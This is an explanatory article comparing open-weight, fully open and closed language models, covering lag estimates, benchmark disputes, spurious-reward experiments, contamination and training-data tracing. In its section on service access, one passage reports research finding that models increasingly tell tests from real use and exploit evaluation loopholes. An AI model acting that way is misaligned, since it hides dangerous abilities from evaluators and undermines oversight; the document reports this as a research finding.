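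After ChatGPT appeared, many small teams tried to catch up by training downloadable models on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on base models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights, using up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and programming, more imitation data brought little or no improvement, while a larger base model helped a lot. The imitation models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style without its accuracy, and the raters often didn't notice. The researchers concluded that open developers should focus on better base models.

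Imitation has since become more useful for reasoning. DeepSeek tuned Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B on worked solutions from R1, and Ettinger and colleagues compare the result with Alibaba's own tuned version. DeepSeek's version scored 70.3 on the 2024 AIME mathematics problems, against 15.7 for Alibaba's. It did worse at following instructions on IFBench (23.8 against 36.7), and much worse on AlpacaEval, in which a model judges chat answers (26.2 against 81.9). The 2023 warning therefore still partly holds, because copying another model's output can greatly improve one ability without improving others as much.

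Meanwhile the base models improved. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* combines four benchmarks from each period into one score, setting the period's best result on each benchmark to 100. Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 in 2023, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o 95.5. GPT-4o was then seven months old, and OpenAI had already released models that reason before they answer.

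### How a lag in months is calculated

A difference of a few points on a benchmark is hard to interpret, so researchers often convert it into time. They take the best open-weight model on a given day and look back to when a closed model first scored as high:

lag(t) = t − s, where s is the first day on which C(s) ≥ O(t)

Here O(t) is the best open-weight score by day t, and C(s) is the best closed score by day s.

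Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied this method to a long-running index from Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points, and the leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so the open-weight lag was about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

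A model's lag grows by one day every day because its score stays the same, so the lag is smallest on release day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot AI released the weights on 4 November. If an open-weight model is released 60 days behind and remains the best open-weight model for 120 days, its lag rises from 60 to 180 days and averages 120, twice the release-day figure.

Raschka's release-day figures show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B came out 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in January 2025, Kimi K3 95 days behind in July 2026, and Ergo 175 days behind in December.

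Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, avoids the launch-day problem by averaging the lag over every day in a period. It found that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The average difference was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

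The four-month figure depends on a generous rule. Scores on the index are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. For example, Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, had a best estimate of 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). Its plausible range ran from 148.4 to 159.3, so it might have been as good as Gemini 3 Pro or later models. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

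### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tests matters even more than the rule. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks measured how long open models took to reach a series of score thresholds after a closed model first reached them. It found that open models were about 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions are not freely available. On both kinds, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

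The most likely reason is that developers of open-weight models tune them more closely to public tests, or train on text that contains the questions. Epoch AI thinks its own estimate may be too low for this reason. But the private results may exaggerate the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other hosting companies, and a faulty setup can lower the scores. Some closed developers have also had access to supposedly private questions. OpenAI, for example, has seen many of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. The gap in ordinary use may lie between the two sets of figures, or be larger than both if closed developers learn more from their paying customers.

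The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency, found a gap in the middle of this range. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as probably the best open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, and rates its overall ability about level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

| Estimate | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, generous rule | January–May 2026, average | 4 months |
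| Epoch AI, strict rule | January–May 2026, average | 6 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | June 2026, at release | About 6 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo | 3 December 2026 | About 6 months |

Raschka's three-month figure may partly reflect real progress since the spring. Mozilla reports that the gap on Epoch AI's index had narrowed to five points by 1 September, after the release of Kimi K3, though one strong release can't establish a trend. In February, Lambert (2026) predicted in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the best open models would stay six to nine months behind, and argued that averaged indexes make the gap look smaller than it is.

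Most of these estimates also ignore closed models that the public can't use. Raschka and Epoch AI point out that companies may have reached a given level privately before they released anything. CAISI tested one such model, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organizations. Mythos Preview scored 57% on a test of building software exploits. Two publicly released closed models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, scored 41% and 38%, and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. The gap between open-weight models and the best models inside the companies is therefore probably wider than these estimates suggest, but outsiders can't measure how much wider.

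### The gap by task

CAISI's results show how much the gap depends on the task. All figures are percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Olympiad science (FrontierScience) | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
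| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Translating programs (PortBench, not public) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The models' mathematics scores are nearly equal, but they are also close to 100%, so the test is too easy to show differences between the models. The same is largely true of GPQA.

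**Coding.** GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 36 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. The two benchmarks test different work, so contamination may not explain the whole difference. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6.

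Other coding results are closer. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 ranked first when it entered an arena where developers vote on website code without knowing which model wrote it. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, K3 scored 88.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8. The gap was wider on FrontierSWE, a harder set of software tasks, where K3 scored 81.2 and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.6. Most of these figures come from the companies that sell the models. Lambert expects open models to stay close in coding because public code is plentiful and a program can check the answers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on user feedback, which few open developers have in comparable amounts.

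**Long tasks.** Mozilla also compared the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, and estimated that open models lag by about 4.4 months. Since the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months in Mozilla's data, they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models can. Mozilla found that the task length for open models doubles every 3.9 months, so the gap would close in about 11 months if both trends continued. This projection is tentative because it relies on what Mozilla calls a simplified reproduction, and it conflicts with the widening gap on private benchmarks.

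**Knowledge work and long documents.** Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points on GDPval-AA, a set of professional tasks. Under the usual Elo formula, that lead means a judge would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. When models had to find several facts scattered through a million tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%.

**Images.** Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test in which models interpret photographs of partly assembled furniture.

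Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones in cybersecurity have been fairly consistent. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a gap of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the earlier GLM-5.2, which matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on narrow tasks, but only Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier, on longer simulated attacks. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models, so the gap may be narrowing.

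**Other languages.** None of these comparisons reports a separate lag for languages other than English, and none of the nine current benchmarks in CAISI's assessment is multilingual. The best recent evidence on performance in other languages comes from comparisons between open-weight and fully open models.

### Models and the systems around them

Some of these comparisons are between a downloadable model and a product that can use more than one model. Mozilla notes that its index scores for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are for deployed systems with fallbacks, in which another model may answer some requests. If the fallback model is weaker, the score understates the main model's ability, but it is still the right score for a customer who can buy only the whole system.

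CAISI dealt with this by testing the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off. This measures ability better, but ordinary customers can't use the models that way. CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and repeated two of Z.ai's published results to check the installation. Scores still fell by 5 to 10% without a mathematics prompt that Z.ai recommends.

Tools raise a similar difficulty. Downloaded weights come without any, so a test that allows tools also measures the work of whoever connected them.

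### Fully open against open-weight models

Researchers usually compare fully open models with open-weight models of similar size. Ettinger and colleagues compared Olmo 3.1 Think 32B with Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, which is the same size but came out more than seven months earlier.

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B (fully open) | Qwen 3 32B (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 78.1 | 70.9 |
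| IFEval (following instructions) | 93.8 | 86.5 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| HumanEvalPlus (short programs) | 91.5 | 91.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (harder programs) | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 57.5 | 67.3 |

Across the paper's 16 tests, Olmo averages 75.9 and Qwen 75.1. Without IFBench, Qwen leads by 77.6 to 76.5. Liu and colleagues mention that Ai2's reinforcement-learning data includes prompts in the style of IFEval and IFBench, which probably explains much of Olmo's lead on IFBench. Training on such prompts is legitimate, and the prompts are public, but the result is weak evidence of how the models compare on other kinds of tasks.

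Smaller models show a similar pattern in the *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), which compares chatbots without letting them reason first.

| Test | Apertus 1.5 8B (fully open) | Olmo 3 7B (fully open) | Qwen3.5 9B (open-weight) | Llama 3.1 8B (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 87.1 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 75.0 |
| IFBench | 35.3 | 28.3 | 34.3 | 25.7 |
| MMLU | 70.5 | 67.1 | 83.7 | 72.4 |
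| GPQA | 27.2 | 31.5 | 57.6 | 26.6 |
| MATH-500 | 51.2 | 77.2 | 87.2 | 47.6 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 68.8 | 81.6 | 88.3 | 65.1 |
| Global-MMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 59.4 | 46.4 | 74.6 | 56.9 |

Apertus leads on following instructions, but Qwen3.5 is far ahead on knowledge, mathematics and code. Among the larger models that Xu and colleagues tested, with 22 to 70 billion weights, the best fully open model trailed the best open-weight one by 2 points on MMLU, 9 on HumanEval and 18 on GPQA. But the fully open Olmo 3.1 led on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, with 68.8 against 66.2 for Llama 3.3.

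The deficit disappears on some tests in languages other than English. On six multilingual tests for base models, mostly of everyday reasoning and reading comprehension, the original Apertus 8B averaged 50.3 and its successor 49.5, while Qwen3.5 9B averaged 48.3. Apertus again falls well behind on translated questions about academic subjects. It seems to handle many languages well but to have less factual knowledge in all of them.

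Liu and colleagues report the most favourable result for a fully open model. Instella-MoE Think averaged 73.2 on 12 tests, ahead of Google's Gemma-4-E4B at 70.5 and Qwen3.5-4B at 69.7. It beat the Qwen model on AIME 2025 (73.4 against 51.9) but scored lower on GPQA (61.2 against 69.6). Its overall lead is less impressive because it takes about four times as much memory as the Qwen model. It uses fewer weights per token (2.8 billion) but has 16 billion in total. The Qwen model may also have been tested without thinking mode, since the paper marks the Gemma results as using that mode but not the Qwen results.

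### One model, two sets of scores

Developers ran these comparisons to test their own models against others, and the settings they chose can change the results. Ettinger et al. and Xu et al. both tested Olmo 3.1 Think 32B with reasoning switched on.

| Test | Score from Ai2 | Score from the Apertus team |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 80.6 | 80.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 78.1 | 78.8 |
| MMLU | 86.4 | 82.7 |
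| MATH | 96.2 | 74.9 |
| GPQA | 57.5 | 39.7 |
| IFBench | 68.1 | 23.0 |

The AIME scores agree, so the model was evidently working properly in both evaluations. The other differences probably come from the prompts, the length limits or the way the software extracted the final answer. They are large enough to change the ranking. With reasoning on, Apertus 1.5 8B scored 44.3 on IFBench, which is 21 points above one of Olmo's two scores and 24 points below the other.

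Both teams may have acted in good faith. A team knows which prompt and format suit its own model, and can easily miss a problem with someone else's. Both projects publish their evaluation code, so an outsider could find the cause. Because such problems are easy to miss, a lead of a few points in a developer's own table is weak evidence.

Developers can also tune a model to the tests they watch during training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* urged developers to hold out some tests during development and to state which ones they had monitored. Xu and colleagues did this for Apertus 1.5, though few open-weight developers disclose this much. From instruction tuning to the final model, the 8B version gained 7.7 points on the tests that guided its development but only 3.5 on six held-out tests. The 70B version gained 9.0 and 3.2 points respectively. Overfitting may not explain the whole difference, because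 the held-out set includes no tests of chat or instruction following, where post-training usually helps most.

### Why do fully open models fall behind?

Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 was trained on about six times as many tokens as Olmo 3, which means about six times as much computation for models of equal size. This is a natural explanation for Olmo 3's knowledge deficit, because a model learns most of its facts in pretraining.

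But computation doesn't explain every difference in performance, because what a developer trains on can matter as much as how long it trains. A common estimate is that pretraining takes six operations per weight per token. By that rule, the first Apertus 70B, with 15 trillion tokens, used almost six times as much computation as Olmo 3 32B, and about as much as Qwen 3 32B. Yet as a base model it averaged 42.6 on reasoning, mathematics and code, against Olmo's 67.5. Apertus scored higher on the multilingual tests, by 52.7 to 46.4. Its Swiss developers had spread its training over many languages, while Ai2 concentrated on English, mathematics and code.

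Kimi K3 has almost 90 times as many weights as the largest Olmo 3 model. This difference in size surely explains much of the performance gap between Olmo and the leading open-weight models, but not the deficits in the tables above, which compare models of roughly similar size.

**Restricted data.** Fully open developers often leave out text that they can't redistribute or whose owners object. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025), researchers connected with Apertus trained models with 1.5 billion weights with and without pages from sites that had opted out of AI crawling. Leaving those pages out hardly affected general knowledge, but the models did worse in specialized fields such as biomedicine when major publishers were missing. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) used only openly licensed and public-domain text. Their 7-billion-weight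 models performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size trained with similar amounts of compute. Both results suggest that these restrictions reduce performance modestly, though the models were small and Llama 2 is no longer a strong model. A larger model that trains for longer could run out of good permitted text.

Less post-training accounts for some of the deficit in openly documented models. Ettinger and colleagues reduced it with Olmo 3.1 by continuing reinforcement learning for longer. Instella-MoE's base model scored 76.7 against 79.5 for Qwen3.5-4B, and post-training then put Instella-MoE ahead. But the larger gaps already exist in base models. On reasoning, mathematics and code, Olmo's 32B base model averaged 67.5, while the slightly smaller Qwen3.5 27B averaged 82.8. Better post-training could hide some of that difference but probably wouldn't remove it.

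### The effect of openness itself

Openness can affect performance only indirectly, because publishing a dataset after training doesn't change the weights. It can limit the data a developer is willing to use and make the work harder to fund if competitors can copy it. A fair test would have one laboratory train two models with the same budget and methods, using all the data it could obtain for one and only data it could release for the other. No published study appears to have done this at the scale of a current chatbot. The opt-out experiment comes closest, but it tested only one restriction, and only in small models.

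NVIDIA has a large budget and publishes much of its training data, so its models offer a rough way to separate the effect of resources from that of secrecy. In Xu and colleagues' tests of factual knowledge, its Nemotron 3.5 base model averaged 58.0, compared with 51.5 for Olmo 3 32B and 67.7 for Qwen3.5 27B. This fits the view that resources matter more, but the three models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle the question.

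Openness can also improve the performance of fully open models. AMD built Instella-MoE's post-training largely on datasets that Ai2 and NVIDIA had released, and the model scored slightly higher than Ai2's own 7-billion-weight Think model, 73.2 to 72.0. AMD could start from Ai2's finished recipe instead of repeating the experiments behind it. However, open-weight and closed developers can use the same datasets, so releasing them does not necessarily narrow the gap.

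## What can outsiders check with each kind of access?

People who can only send messages to a chatbot can find out how it behaves, but seldom why. Researchers can experiment on the model itself if they can download its weights. If the training data is public, they can also look up what the model learned from. Answering a few questions also requires access to a company's internal records.

| Question | Service | Weights | Weights, data, code and checkpoints | Access inside the company |
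|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does the model answer these prompts? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can someone repeat the experiment years later? | Only if the company keeps the model available | Yes | Yes | Only if the company agrees |
| How does the model respond to further training? | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the training data contain this text? | Indirect signs | Indirect signs | Yes | Yes, if the company kept the data |
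| When in training did an ability appear? | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the company kept checkpoints |
| What did the company's system do in a particular incident? | Only in the user's own conversations | No | No | Yes, if the company kept logs |

### Use through a service

An ordinary account is enough to measure what a chatbot does. HELM, for example, compared open and closed models by their answers to the same questions. This method works even if the developer publishes nothing. When researchers use it on a finished product, they also test the filters and instructions that customers get.

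The results may soon be out of date, because the company can change the model. Stoltz and colleagues therefore advise social scientists to start with small, open models and to put more weight on whether others can replicate a finding than on benchmark scores. They also point out that researchers can run a downloaded model on their own computers. This matters for confidential material such as interview transcripts, because OpenAI keeps prompts for 30 days even after the user deletes them.

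Tests can also mislead when a model behaves differently under test. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Tests of open models have the same problem, but people with the weights can at least examine the calculations behind an answer.

### Random rewards and downloadable weights

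A series of experiments that began in June 2025 shows how much researchers can learn from weights alone. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several open models with RLVR. They kept the questions and the training algorithm, GRPO, but replaced the usual reward for correct answers with worse ones, including one assigned by coin toss.

Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight mathematics model from Alibaba. Before the training, it solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table gives the change after 300 training steps.

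| What earned a reward | Change in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's most common answer before training | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss) | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | +13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss gave the model no information about which ones were right, yet it produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Changing the chance of a reward from 50% to 70%, 30% or 0.1% still led to gains of 15 to 20 points. With no rewards, the model didn't change.

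Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed at the same level or got worse when trained with random or otherwise meaningless rewards, and the OLMo 2 models improved clearly only with correct ones. This was a problem because many researchers had tested new training methods mainly on Qwen models. When Shao and colleagues tried two of those methods on other model families, the methods often failed.

The gains also shrank on newer problems. On the 2024 AIME competition, random rewards raised the Qwen model's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems appeared after the developers had collected their training data, correct rewards clearly did better than the others, which changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

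### What did random rewards strengthen?

Shao and colleagues suspected that training had strengthened the model's existing habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before the experiment, 65% of its answers contained code, although it couldn't run the code and wrote out what the result might be. It solved 61% of the problems it answered with code and 28% of the rest. (A table in the paper gives 35% for the rest, but only 28% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Training with random rewards increased the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

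The team then made the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 21.6 points. But the use of code can't explain all of the gains from training. When the team rewarded particular wrong answers only if they contained no Python, the Qwen model's MATH-500 score rose as much as it had without that condition.

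Shao and colleagues proposed that random rewards can strengthen a habit because of clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one batch of answers can shift the model. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, so without clipping, random rewards should raise a token's probability as often as they lower it. With clipping, once a token's probability has moved outside the limits, only updates that move it back towards the allowed range still count.

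Suppose a token has a probability of 0.85 and the clipping limit, ε, is 0.2:

- Lower limit: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- Upper limit: 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02

A token that starts at a probability of 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. Its probability can't exceed 1, so it can never cross the upper limit and get pushed back down, but it can fall below 0.68 and get pushed back up. Over many steps, this favours tokens that the model already considers likely. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and its probability can cross either one, so the pushes roughly cancel.

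Without clipping, the Qwen model didn't show the same rise in code use and accuracy over 650 steps. That supports the explanation, though runs without clipping varied widely and some improved by chance. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper, but in the February 2026 version they name clipping as the reason random rewards can strengthen existing behaviors.

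### Had the model seen the test?

A month after the first paper, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offered a simpler explanation for the difference between Qwen and Llama. They gave each model the first 60% of every MATH-500 problem to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly for 273 of the 500 problems (54.6%), while Llama 3.1 8B did so for 19 (3.8%). The Qwen model also answered 53.6% of the problems correctly, even though the prompt omitted the end of each question.

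Qwen's exact completion rate fell to zero on a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which is newer than the model. These results are very hard to explain unless the older problems were in Qwen's training data. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that Alibaba acknowledged possible contamination in its report on Qwen2.5-Math, because the training and test problems in the MATH collection are so similar.

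Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems from random numbers, so no model could have memorized them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with 5 and 10 steps. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved its results. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding incorrect answers ruined its performance. They concluded that contamination was the main cause of the earlier gains and ruled out general mathematical ability.

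This second experiment is less conclusive than the first, because competition problems and long decimal calculations differ in more than whether the model has seen them before. A habit that helps with one may not help with the other. Wu and colleagues also used a different reward for the arithmetic, giving partial credit for close answers because the model would almost never have matched so many decimal places exactly.

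The two teams disagree mainly about what clipping strengthened. Wu and colleagues accept that it favours likely tokens, but they think that in this case those tokens were part of memorized solutions. Both explanations could be true of the same model, since a memorized solution may contain Python.

### Scores that started too low

Part of the gain may have come from a poor starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen base models did much better without the chat template, the standard formatting that marks who is speaking. Reinforcement learning largely brought the mathematics model up to the score it could already reach without the template.

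*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by Shao's team, reports a similar result. Without any training, an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as the coin toss did.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised the same objection to a wider group of papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. According to Stoltz and colleagues, the three tried to reproduce the claims of seven papers on reinforcement learning and found that the scores reported for models before training were often far too low. Anyone could make these checks because the weights were public.

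### Rival explanations

*Exploration vs Exploitation* rejects the clipping explanation and attributes the gains to the strength of the model. Random rewards do less harm to a model that answers most questions correctly, because they reinforce few wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that the first paper found clipping too weak to carry a useful signal and found gains on models other than Qwen. The review considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

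Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the model-strength explanation in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, using Ai2's public checkpoints. They took two saved copies of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and one from after 5 billion tokens of mid-training on more specialized text. They trained both copies on exactly the same answers and random rewards, 16 times for each set of answers.

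| Source of the answers | Average gain, earlier copy | Average gain, later copy |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later copy | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

Both copies received the same number of accidental rewards for wrong answers, so that number can't explain why the later copy gained more. Something about the model's state before the training must matter as well.

This study used newly generated problems in the style of GSM8K, a well-known set of school arithmetic problems, so the gains can't have come from leaked test questions. Random rewards can therefore sometimes work without the model having memorized the test, though this doesn't weaken the evidence that Qwen had memorized MATH-500.

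### What public data could settle

Alibaba has not released Qwen's training data. Outsiders can show that the model recalls test problems, but they can't find out how many copies it was trained on, whether those copies included solutions, or at which stage of training they appeared. They also can't remove the problems from the data, repeat the training and check whether random rewards stop working. That experiment would come closest to settling the dispute about Qwen, but it requires both the data and a large amount of computing power.

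Ettinger and colleagues used the coin-toss experiment on Olmo 3, whose training data is public, to check whether any contamination remained after removing text that overlapped with the test questions. They reasoned that if the base model had memorized those questions, training it with random rewards should make it produce the memorized answers and raise its scores. Performance stayed flat or fell on every benchmark they used.

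They treat this as evidence that the removal worked, but a flat result is weak evidence on its own because a model may fail to improve for other reasons. Mao and colleagues' results complicate the interpretation further, since the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 gained a lot from random rewards late in mid-training on their generated problems. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because the problems and training settings differed. But they suggest that the coin-toss experiment is an unreliable test for contamination, whether or not the model improves.

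Anyone can search Olmo 3's public training data for the questions instead of relying on that test. This isn't possible with Qwen, whose training data isn't public.

Public checkpoints also let Mao and colleagues find out when random rewards began to work. For each OLMo 2 checkpoint, they compared the effects of correct and random rewards on the generated problems.

| Point in training | Starting score | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
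|---|---|---|---|
| After 34 billion tokens | Not stated | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| After 3,896 billion tokens (end of pretraining) | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| After 5 billion tokens of mid-training | 13.5% | Not stated | 26.8 points |

The last figure is less impressive than it looks. Only four of the eight runs reached a high score. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

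Shi and colleagues list the data sources for each stage of OLMo 2's training, and those added in mid-training include a mathematics collection with GSM8K problems. Random rewards may have started to help when they did because the model had just become familiar with that type of problem. A researcher could test this by repeating the mid-training without the mathematics collection.

Ettinger and colleagues made such a comparison for Olmo 3. They trained two early base models on different mid-training data, then applied the same reinforcement learning to both. The model whose mid-training data contained too little worked reasoning didn't learn to write longer solutions or check its answers. An outsider with only the finished weights could not have traced this to mid-training.

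### Searching the training text

Researchers can audit a public corpus without running a model at all. Searches of this kind uncovered the pornography in LAION and the benchmark material in BLOOM's training text. They can also show how unreliable a claim of "unseen" text can be. Shi and colleagues looked for passages that OLMo 2 had not trained on, and split each candidate into overlapping runs of 13 tokens. They then calculated:

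η = (distinct runs that occur in the training data) / (all distinct runs in the passage)

Passages were kept only if η was below 20%. No candidate from arXiv papers or from a collection of mathematical code and proofs passed. So a developer that sets text aside for testing may still have trained on much of the same wording.

Auditors can also start from a model's answer, without a prior suspicion. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds passages in the answer that also appear word for word in the model's training data. For the largest OLMo 2 model, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

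Reading all of that text for every answer would take far too long, so Ai2 sorted it in advance. The index arranges every position in the text by the words that follow it, much as a dictionary arranges its entries. The program can then find a phrase by repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion positions. To trace an answer, the tool:

1. finds the longest passages that match the training data exactly, without running past the end of a sentence;
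2. keeps the most unusual ones, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer;
3. retrieves up to ten documents for each passage;
4. ranks the documents by how closely they relate to the conversation.

The tool measures how unusual a passage is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. Passages with the lowest products come first, which favors long passages with rare words. Tracing an answer of about 458 tokens took 4.5 seconds on average.

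Liu and colleagues give three examples of matching OLMo's output to its training data. A user can trace the claim that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair to the web pages that contain it and judge whether those pages are reliable. A phrase in a Tolkien-style story matched a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. When OLMo solved a 2024 AIME problem, one line of its calculation exactly matched the post-training data.

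Exact matching misses text that someone has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code after renaming the variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on fragments of 7 tokens. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than the rival on a measure of how high the true source ranks in the results, because every renamed variable breaks the match.

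According to Liu and colleagues, anyone with access to a model's full training data could run the tool, so OpenAI or Anthropic could let users trace answers to the training data without publishing it. Users would then have to trust that the company had indexed all of it.

### Detecting training text without the data

When the training data is private, researchers try to infer from a model's responses whether it trained on a particular text. This is called membership inference. Most methods look at the probabilities the model gives to the tokens in the text, on the assumption that these are higher for text it trained on. Anyone with the weights can calculate these probabilities, but a service that hosts the model may not reveal them.

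The usual measure of accuracy is the area under the curve, or AUC. If a detector compares one text from the training data with one from outside it, the AUC is the chance that it ranks the two correctly. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Testing a detector of training data requires texts that the model certainly trained on and texts that it certainly did not. For most models, outsiders can't confirm either. Early tests therefore chose texts by date, using Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as the training texts and articles from after 2023 as the others. But a detector can separate these based on the newer names and events in the later articles, even if it can't identify what the model trained on.

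Shi and colleagues used OLMo 2's public data to build a fairer test, OLMo-Detect. They matched its two sets of texts in wording and, where possible, in date and quality. To check the match, they trained a simple classifier on the words alone. It scored 0.50, no better than chance, so it could not tell the two sets apart.

They then tried 18 detection methods on models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Two methods tied for the best score, 0.68. One of them, among the simplest tested, compares how well the model predicts a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. Results depended heavily on the type of text, and mathematics was the easiest to detect. When the two sets no longer matched, some scores shifted by up to 0.42, which suggests that many earlier results were unreliable.

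Post-training data is even harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues reran Olmo 3's post-training without some of Ai2's examples, so they knew exactly which examples each model had been trained on. In their test, called WildTrace, the best of 12 main detection methods averaged 0.529. Classifiers that used only the text scored 0.52 to 0.53 when the team picked the best one for each task, so the detection methods hardly improved on them.

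These results matter to authors who suspect that a company trained on their work. A detector with an AUC of 0.68 would rank a pair of texts wrongly about a third of the time, which is far too often to prove anything about a single book. Word-for-word completion, as in the Qwen experiment, is much stronger evidence, but a model that can't complete a text may still have been trained on it.

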